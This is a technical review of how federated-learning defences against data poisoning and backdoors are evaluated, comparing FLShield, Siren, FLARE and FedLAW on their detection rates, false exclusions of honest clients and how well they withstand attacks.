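Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on federated-learning defences and found six common problems in their experiments. The survey included the 2021 Siren paper but not FLShield.

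| Problem | How common it is |
|---|---|
| Datasets that are hard to poison | MNIST accounts for about 30% of the datasets used |
| Clients with similar data | About 50% of papers use IID data |
| A slow training algorithm | About 40% use FedSGD |
| Small systems only | Only 24% test settings with very many devices |
| Weak attacks | About 40% use simple attacks such as label flipping |
| Only overall results | Only 4% report results for individual clients |

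According to the paper's abstract, 30% of papers use *only* MNIST. In the paper's list of the 50 papers, just six (12%) do, while MNIST makes up a little under 30% of all dataset choices.

To find out how much these problems matter, Khan and colleagues re-tested three defences: the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from earlier ones and removes clients whose updates don't fit the prediction. FedRecover repairs a poisoned model after training, using stored updates.

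Results varied widely by dataset. With 20% of clients malicious and a trimmed mean, an attack lowered accuracy by less than one point on MNIST but by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. FLDetector classified every client correctly on slightly altered versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but missed every attacker on FEMNIST, where clients' handwriting differs naturally.

How researchers split the data among clients also affects accuracy under attack. In the ten-group split, which FLShield and Siren both use, clients in the same group have nearly the same mix of classes. Under attack on Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean's accuracy fell from 84% to 75% as Khan and colleagues made this split more uneven. With a Dirichlet split, which also makes neighbouring clients differ, accuracy fell from 80% to 59%. A stronger attack reduced it to 51%.

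Some of the problems make attacks look too strong. In FedSGD, each client computes one gradient per round, whereas in federated averaging each client trains for longer before reporting. On MNIST, FedSGD took 2,000 rounds, and the attack cut accuracy from 96% to 81%. Federated averaging reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack cut accuracy only to 96% because attackers had much less time.

Scale can have a similar effect. Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts by about 300,000 users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. An attacker would need 60,000 clients to reach the usual malicious share of 20%. With fewer than 2% malicious, the attack had no effect even on plain averaging, so a defence tested under those conditions would look successful even if it did nothing.

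FLDetector had the clearest failure in adaptive tests. Khan and colleagues designed an attack that keeps malicious updates close to FLDetector's predictions. The table shows the results with 20% of clients malicious, converted to TPR and TNR.

| Dataset | Federated averaging: TPR | TNR | FedSGD: TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 99% | 0% | 55% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 94% | 70% | 38% |
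| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 83% | 67% | 65% |
| FEMNIST | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

With federated averaging, FLDetector missed every attacker on three datasets. On Fashion-MNIST with FedSGD, it excluded 70% of malicious clients but also 62% of honest ones, which is only slightly better than excluding clients at random. The FEMNIST results show little about the effect of adaptation, because FLDetector had missed every attacker on that dataset even before the attackers adapted.

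These errors affect any later step that relies on detection. When FLDetector's output had error rates of 30% for both honest and malicious clients, FedRecover restored accuracy to only 67%, compared with 82% without an attack.

Overall accuracy can also hide the damage. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the training images from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes and again attacked the trimmed mean. Overall accuracy was 48%, higher than the 43% they measured under attack on the full dataset. But the average of the ten class accuracies was only 27%, because the model did much better on the one class that kept all its images.

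Most tests also omit attackers who use different methods at once or switch methods between rounds. Yue and colleagues tested both, training with 30 clients on three datasets. FreqFed, a defence that clusters updates, resisted two attacks separately but did much worse when half the attackers used each. Mixing attacks didn't always help the attackers. Balance, which compares updates with a reference, lost less accuracy to two mixtures than to one of the attacks alone.

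Their own defence runs several aggregation rules in each round and keeps the result with the lowest loss on 100 examples held by the server. Averaged over the attacks, it lost well under 10 points of accuracy, even when 30–50% of clients were malicious. They then designed a new attack that did 5–15% more damage than existing ones, so this defence is also not safe against attackers who adapt.

### Backdoor defences under common settings

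*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared many backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions and found errors in published attack code. Most of this code adds the trigger after the software has rescaled the image, although a real attacker can change only the original image. Correcting a related mistake made one attack much weaker.

In the main tests, 10% of clients were malicious and the server selected clients at random. On CIFAR-10 it drew ten of 100 clients each round, one of them malicious on average. The attack started from a trained model and lasted 300 rounds. Dao and colleagues also tested an attack in which all malicious clients took part in a single round and enlarged their updates. The table shows how often a fixed trigger produced the attacker's answer, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack window.

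| Defence | Repeated attack | Single enlarged attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% |
| Median | 59.5% | 49.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% |
| RFA | 81.0% | 23.3% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% |

The ranking of Krum and the trimmed mean reverses between the columns. Enlarged updates are extreme, so the trimmed mean removes them, but they resemble each other, so Krum tends to choose one. Repeated updates of normal size are harder for the trimmed mean to filter out. Results for only one of these attacks could therefore favour either defence, depending on which attack was reported.

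RFA and the trimmed mean also made the repeated backdoor more successful than plain averaging did. Kabir and colleagues had found the same for RFA on Fashion-MNIST, so that surprising result was probably not specific to their setup.

Defences that try to identify malicious updates mostly did poorly. The next table covers the repeated attack with a fixed trigger. Precision is the share of excluded updates that were malicious.

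| Defence | TPR | Precision | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 11.5% | 4.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepSight | 10.4% | 6.7% | 68.2% |
| BackdoorIndicator | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% |
| FLDetector | 20.0% | 40.0% | 51.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 83.0% | 83.0% | 12.2% |

Dao and colleagues calculated TPR and precision only for rounds with at least one malicious client. Such rounds have on average about 1.5 malicious clients out of ten, so excluding clients at random would give a precision of about 15%. FLAME, DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator all had lower precision than that. Multi-Krum did best, but it used the true number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't know.

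In the tests by Dao and colleagues, a distributed backdoor succeeded against FLAME 49.6% of the time. In the comparison by Kabir and colleagues, FLAME held the same type of backdoor to 4.7% on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues used non-IID data and made 10% of clients malicious, while Kabir and colleagues apparently used IID data and made 40% malicious. A test with a smaller share of attackers is therefore not necessarily easier.

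The strongest attack, IBA, optimises its trigger for the model instead of using a fixed pattern. It succeeded 100% of the time against all the detection methods, even though multi-Krum excluded 81.8% of the malicious updates. Part of this success doesn't come from poisoning, so excluding malicious updates can't prevent it. Optimised triggers worked up to 60% of the time before any malicious client had sent an update, because they exploit features that the model already associates with the target class.

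### Applying the same checks to FLShield and Siren

Dao and colleagues tested neither FLShield nor Siren. They also assume that the server has no clean data, which rules out Siren's root test set but would allow FLShield's validators. The table shows whether the original experiments on each system have the six problems that Khan and colleagues identified.

| Check | FLShield | Siren (2021) |
|---|---|---|
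| Datasets | Digits, clothing, photographs and loan records | Clothing and photographs |
| Client data | IID, two artificial splits and a natural one | IID and the ten-group split; photographs IID only |
| Training | Federated averaging | Federated averaging |
| Scale | 51 or 100 clients | 10 to 200 clients |
| Attacks | Reversed updates, label flipping, three types of backdoor, false reports | Reversed updates, label flipping, one targeted attack |
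| Results | By class for targeted attacks, with TPR and TNR; none by client | Mostly overall accuracy; none by client |

FLShield does better on this list, mainly because its evaluation includes loan data, covers a wider range of attacks and measures detection directly. Neither paper tests its system at the scale of a phone network or shows whether some honest clients end up with a much worse model than others.

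FLShield's entry for its Dirichlet split is weaker than it looks, because the split follows an earlier backdoor paper that, according to Dao and colleagues, used a parameter of 0.9. Lower values make the data more uneven, and Khan and colleagues tested values from 0.5 down to 0.1.

FLShield's backdoor tests would benefit from optimised triggers, because a trigger the model already responds to might need a smaller dose than the fixed trigger in the dose experiment.

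## False exclusions and missed attackers compared

FLShield excludes about half of the updates in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. Siren excludes no clients until one raises an alarm, but it can then exclude almost all of them and may ban some for much longer than a round. These rules explain much of the difference in the two systems' errors, independently of how well each system tests a model.

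### FLShield's quota

The detection rates that Kabir and colleagues report fit rounds with 25 clients, in which the version with one model per client accepts 13 updates. Suppose that *a* of the 25 updates are malicious and that the server accepts *m* of them. It then accepts 13 − *m* of the 25 − *a* honest updates, so

$$\text{TPR} = 1-\frac{m}{a}, \qquad \text{TNR} = \frac{13-m}{25-a}$$

With ten malicious updates, these formulas also reproduce the rates for the version that ranks models by their mean over classes. Therefore, once the number of attackers is fixed, each rate determines the other.

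If the ranking is perfect, the server accepts no malicious updates as long as there are at least 13 honest ones. The TNR is then

$$\text{TNR} = \min\left(1, \frac{13}{25-a}\right)$$

The table shows the results of a perfect ranking.

| Malicious updates | Honest updates excluded | Malicious updates accepted | TPR | TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 of 25 | 0 | – | 52% |
| 5 | 7 of 20 | 0 | 100% | 65% |
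| 10 | 2 of 15 | 0 | 100% | 86.67% |
| 12 | 0 of 13 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 13 | 0 of 12 | 1 | 92% | 100% |
| 20 | 0 of 5 | 8 | 60% | 100% |

The reported TNR of 86.67% is favourable, because the quota excludes the largest number of honest updates when there is no attack. An operator whose system is rarely attacked should expect a TNR close to 52%.

Excluding honest updates may do less harm than it seems to. If all 25 updates are honest and similar, averaging 13 of them instead of 25 increases the random variation in the result by about 39%. With ten attackers, the increase is only 7% compared with removing just the attackers. FLShield also maintained its performance on Fashion-MNIST with 10% of clients malicious, although the quota must have excluded about nine or ten honest updates per round. Each exclusion lasts only one round, so a client that ranks low by chance can contribute again the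 next time the server selects it.

The operator could accept more updates, but would then need to estimate the number of attackers. Accepting 20 of 25 updates would raise the TNR without an attack to 80%, but with six attackers, the operator would accept at least one attacker's update.

The cluster version of FLShield has a less predictable error rate because it accepts half of the clusters, which can differ in size. If K-means puts the 15 honest clients in one cluster and the 10 malicious ones in another, the server can accept all the honest updates and no malicious ones. This explains how the TNR could reach 100% under the distributed backdoor. Without an attack, however, if K-means split the honest clients into clusters of 20 and 5, the server would exclude either 5 or 20 of them, and the excluded clients would probably have similar data.

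### Siren's delay and its bans

Siren has no quota. In a round without alarms, its TNR is 100% and its TPR is zero, so the first poisoned round succeeds. Going back a round limits lasting damage, but every client has already received the poisoned model. The delay matters little if people use the model only after training, but it could matter for a phone keyboard that starts using each new version immediately.

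Honest clients face a different risk from Siren's counters. With ten clients, the server bans a client after the fifth time it judges the client malicious. Suppose the server wrongly judges an honest client malicious with probability *p* in each of 40 rounds, that these errors are independent, and that banned clients cannot return. The probability of a ban is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{40}{k}p^k(1-p)^{40-k}$$

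The table also shows the result for 200 rounds.

| Error rate per round | Honest clients banned within 40 rounds | Honest clients banned within 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 5% | 5% | 97% |
| 10% | 37% | Nearly all |
| 20% | 92% | Nearly all |

Even with a TNR of 90% per round, more than a third of honest clients would be banned by the end of Siren's default training run. If six of the ten clients were honest, the probability of banning at least one of them would be 94%. Longer training makes bans more likely because the counts never go down.

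The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. An average error rate of 5% could mean that the server misjudges a tenth of the clients half of the time and never misjudges the rest. Each client in that tenth would receive its fifth mark after about ten rounds, and nobody else would be banned.

Guo and colleagues do not report a TPR or TNR for Siren, but they plot how often the server judged each of ten clients malicious. The counts were higher for the malicious clients than for the honest ones. Under the attack with reversed updates, however, the server also misjudged some honest clients, which Guo and colleagues link to a loss of accuracy. Without the award that lets banned clients return, the best limit was higher, and with ten clients the server banned a client at its ninth mark. At an error rate of 10%, this higher limit would reduce the share of honest clients banned within 40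 rounds from 37% to about 1.5%, which may explain why it worked best.

In Guo and colleagues' plots, the award widened the gap between honest and malicious clients and reduced the number of misjudgements, but it does not fully restore an honest client's standing. A client with five marks still has four when it returns after two awards, so its next mark leads to another ban. At an error rate of 10%, that would happen after about ten rounds on average. The length of each ban depends on the probability that the server reconsiders banned clients, which Guo and colleagues do not list among their default settings.

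A banned attacker could also earn two awards by sending honest updates, then return and attack again. The server would probably detect the new attack if it inspected that round, but the ban would not have removed the attacker permanently.

### What each system needs

The next table compares the requirements of the two systems. The computation figures use the earlier examples, in which a FLShield validator has 180 images and a Siren client has 60.

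| | FLShield | Siren |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data at the server | None | 100 labelled examples in the experiments |
| Honest majority | Required among clients and validators in each round | Not required, but at least one client must be honest |
| Labelled classes | Required, with more than ten examples before a validator scores a class | Labels required to measure accuracy, but no minimum per class |
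| Extra client computation | 4,680 predictions per validator with one model per client | 120 predictions per client |
| Extra communication | Up to 25 models to each validator and 250 numbers back | One bit from each client |
| Recovery after poisoning | No return to an earlier model, and no reported test | Can go back one round; recovered after ten undefended rounds |
| Length of an exclusion | One round | One round, or longer after a ban |

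FLShield might also recover from poisoning, though this is only an expectation. If the global model has become bad at recognising coats, honest updates should greatly reduce its loss on coats, while updates that continue the attack should not. Loss impact per class would then separate the two groups clearly.

The systems differ most in the share of malicious clients they can withstand. Guo and colleagues report good results with 80% of clients malicious, whereas Kabir and colleagues report results only up to 45% and assume an honest majority. FLShield cannot work at 80% in its present form. With 20 attackers among 25 clients, it would accept eight malicious updates along with all five honest ones, even if it ranked the updates perfectly. Most validators would also be malicious, so the outlier filter would tend to treat honest reports as outliers.

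Changing the quota would not solve this problem, because FLShield has no trusted examples. Suppose 20 clients label a certain kind of garment "shirt" and the other five label it "coat". The server would see the same updates and reports whether the 20 or the five were lying, so no rule that uses only this information can be right in both cases. A few correctly labelled examples at the server would show which group was wrong.

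Siren's server tests models on a root test set of trusted examples, so a good model does not look unusual even when many others are bad. Siren's results with 80% malicious clients are probably due more to this trusted data than to the alarms. Without such data, Siren probably would not have this advantage over FLShield.

The original papers on FLShield and Siren don't compare the two systems directly, and neither do the FLARE and FedLAW papers discussed below. An indirect comparison also works poorly, because the original experiments share only one baseline, plain averaging, and their attacks differ in strength. In the test with reversed updates, the attackers against FLShield send the average honest update with its sign changed, while those against Siren also make it four times as large. On Fashion-MNIST with 40% of clients malicious, FLShield came within 0.3 points of perfect removal and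 Siren within about 0.5 points of training without an attack. The difference is far too small to show which is better under such different conditions.

### Who is wrongly excluded

In both systems, most false exclusions probably affect clients with unusual data. In FLShield, a client without pictures of boots may rank low in round after round. Although each exclusion lasts only one round, a client that is always among the lowest 12 of 25 never contributes. Blending the updates makes this less likely, but the quota still requires the server to exclude some clients every round.

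In Siren, such a client may score too low on the root test set. It may also raise frequent false alarms. Because it keeps training its own model after these alarms, it may gradually drop out of the shared training even before the server bans it.

Wrongly excluding a client can also harm the model, which may fail to learn a class that few other clients have. This happened with Krum and the median on rare digits. Without results for individual clients, it is unclear how often it happens with FLShield or Siren.

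Parsa and colleagues point out that even correct exclusions can leave the remaining data unbalanced. In their experiments, for example, they divide 200 clients into ten groups of 20, one for each class, and in the more uneven setting each group gets 90% of its class's examples. They concentrate the attackers in as few groups as possible, so if 40% of clients are malicious, the attackers make up four entire groups.

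A perfect defence would exclude all 80 attackers and have a TPR and TNR of 100%, but these rates do not measure the data lost with the excluded clients. The remaining clients would hold only about 7% of the examples of each of the four affected classes, compared with about 96% for each of the other six. The four classes would make up about 4% of the remaining data instead of 40%.

### Reputation instead of a single verdict

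One alternative is to give doubtful clients less weight. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE*, argue that fixed rules tend to exclude honest clients with rare data or temporary network problems. Their system keeps a reputation score between 0 and 1 for each client, based on three things:

- whether the client's update points in a similar direction to its earlier ones
- how far the update is from the average update in the round
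- how regularly the client takes part and how steady its response times are

The server compares each client's reputation score with a threshold that changes during training. It gives full weight to clients above the threshold and partial weight to clients between half the threshold and the threshold, and it excludes clients below half the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a client with a score of 0.4 would get 80% of full weight, while one with 0.2 would get none.

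Younesi and colleagues tested their system with and without partial weights on CIFAR-10, using malicious clients that sent random noise. With 5% of clients malicious, accuracy was 92.2% with partial weights and 83.5% without them. With 30% malicious, accuracy was 85.1% with them and 76.7% without. The gap stayed between 8 and 9 points as the number of attackers rose. This suggests that most of the benefit of partial weights came from keeping honest clients, because a benefit from stopping attackers should have grown with their number.

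Partial weights are riskier against backdoors. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server halves their weight, they still contribute about 11% of the average. When Kabir and colleagues averaged representative models, a smaller share was enough for a backdoor to work about half the time. Younesi and colleagues leave backdoors to future work.

FLARE can also exclude honest clients for long periods. According to its pseudocode, a client below half the threshold loses another 0.15 of its reputation every round. The server calculates new scores only for the clients it selects, and it selects only clients with sufficient reputation. An excluded client may therefore be unable to return, although Younesi and colleagues intend the system to let unreliable clients recover. The score for regular participation also penalizes people with poor connections, a group FLARE is supposed to protect.

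Another part of the published method cannot work as written. It measures an update's distance from the average in standard deviations for each parameter, combines these distances, and penalises a total above 2.5. The CIFAR-10 model has 11.2 million parameters, so an ordinary update would have a total of about 3,300, and every client would score almost zero on this part of its reputation. The software presumably rescales the distance.

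The F1 scores that Younesi and colleagues report for FLARE probably measure how well the model classifies images, so it is hard to tell how accurately FLARE detects attackers. Against attackers that switch between honest and malicious behaviour, the scores are 0.916 on MNIST and 0.787 on CIFAR-10. But the same table gives scores of 0.958 and 0.855 when there is no attack, and so no attackers to detect. For two other attacks, the F1 scores are almost identical to the model's accuracies. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the F1 score under one attack is 0.293 and the accuracy is 29.3%.

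The paper also mentions an F1 score of 0.92 for detecting malicious clients in tests used to choose settings. Without the corresponding precision and recall, this score does not show how many honest clients FLARE excluded or how many attackers it missed.

### Learning the weights

FedLAW, the system by Parsa and colleagues, treats the clients' weights as something to learn along with the model. It looks for a model θ and weights w_i that minimise

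$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i(\theta)$$

where f_i is client *i*'s loss. The weights must add up to one, none can exceed a cap *t*, and at most *s* of them can be above zero. Each round has four steps:

1. Clients send their gradients for the current model. The server combines them using the current weights to make a trial model.
2. Clients send back their losses and gradients for the trial model.
3. The server raises a client's weight if its first gradient would help to reduce the weighted loss at the trial model, and lowers it if the client's own loss is high. It then sets all but the *s* highest weights to zero.
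4. The server uses the new weights to combine the gradients from the first step and update the model.

This requires two exchanges with the clients per round, although Parsa and colleagues found that faster learning can make up for the extra communication.

In the experiments, FedLAW could do little with the weights beyond choosing which clients to exclude. Parsa and colleagues set *s* from the true share of attackers, so with 200 clients and 40% malicious, at most 120 clients could have weight. Each weight was capped at 1/(*s* − 10), or 1/110, only about 9% above an equal weight of 1/120. At least 110 clients therefore had to keep some weight, so the server excluded between 80 and 90. FedLAW thus also imposes a quota in these tests, and setting it requires the true share of attackers, which a real server would not know. If the number of attackers is unknown, Parsa and colleagues suggest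 starting with all clients and gradually lowering *s*.

The cap also prevents the weights from correcting much of the imbalance that Parsa and colleagues describe. In the example above, each of the six unaffected classes has about 14 times as many remaining examples as each of the other four, and raising some clients' weights by 9% would hardly change that ratio.

FedLAW still detected attackers well, with recall (the same as TPR here) often close to 100% for flipped labels, reversed gradients and backdoors. The hardest case was a mixed attack, in which half of the attackers reversed their gradients and half sent noisy models. Precision there was 84.8% and recall 89.9% on very uneven CIFAR-10 data with 40% of clients malicious, so FedLAW excluded about 72 of 80 attackers and 13 of 120 honest clients, a TNR of about 89%. FLShield's 100% TPR and 86.67% TNR on the same dataset were measured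 under different attacks and apparently on IID data, so they don't show that FLShield is better at detection.

When a method excludes exactly as many clients as there are attackers, it excludes one honest client for every attacker it misses. On MNIST with 20 attackers among 200 clients, FedLAW's recall under the mixed attack was 70% and its detection accuracy was 94%. It therefore missed six attackers and excluded six honest clients. Its accuracy was only four percentage points above the 90% that accepting every client would have achieved.

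FedLAW's use of losses could also disadvantage clients with difficult data. In one tested setting, if two clients' gradients are equally useful but one client's loss is 0.6 higher, that client's weight falls by 0.006 relative to the other's in a single round. An equal share among 120 clients is 0.0083, so two such rounds could remove most or all of an honest client's weight. The experiments don't test this directly, because the ten groups are the same size and no small group has unusually hard examples.

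Exclusions may also last much longer than in FLShield. On CIFAR-10, the weights usually settled within the first 20 of 400 rounds. An honest client with no weight by then would probably contribute nothing to the rest of training. An attacker who behaved honestly until then might keep its weight, but the mixed attack in the experiments began in the second round.

FedLAW's accuracy was usually among the best in the comparison. With 40% of clients flipping labels on very uneven CIFAR-10 data, it reached 58.9%, compared with 41.2% for plain averaging. But it did badly against the *Little Is Enough* attack, in which malicious clients send the average update with a small shift that stays within the normal range of variation. On very uneven MNIST data with 40% of clients malicious, FedLAW's accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 84.2% for plain averaging. This is probably because these malicious updates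 look more typical than many honest ones, so FedLAW removes honest clients instead to meet its quota. FLARE was also weak against a version of this attack. With 20% of clients malicious, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 29.3%, compared with 87.5% when the attackers flipped labels.
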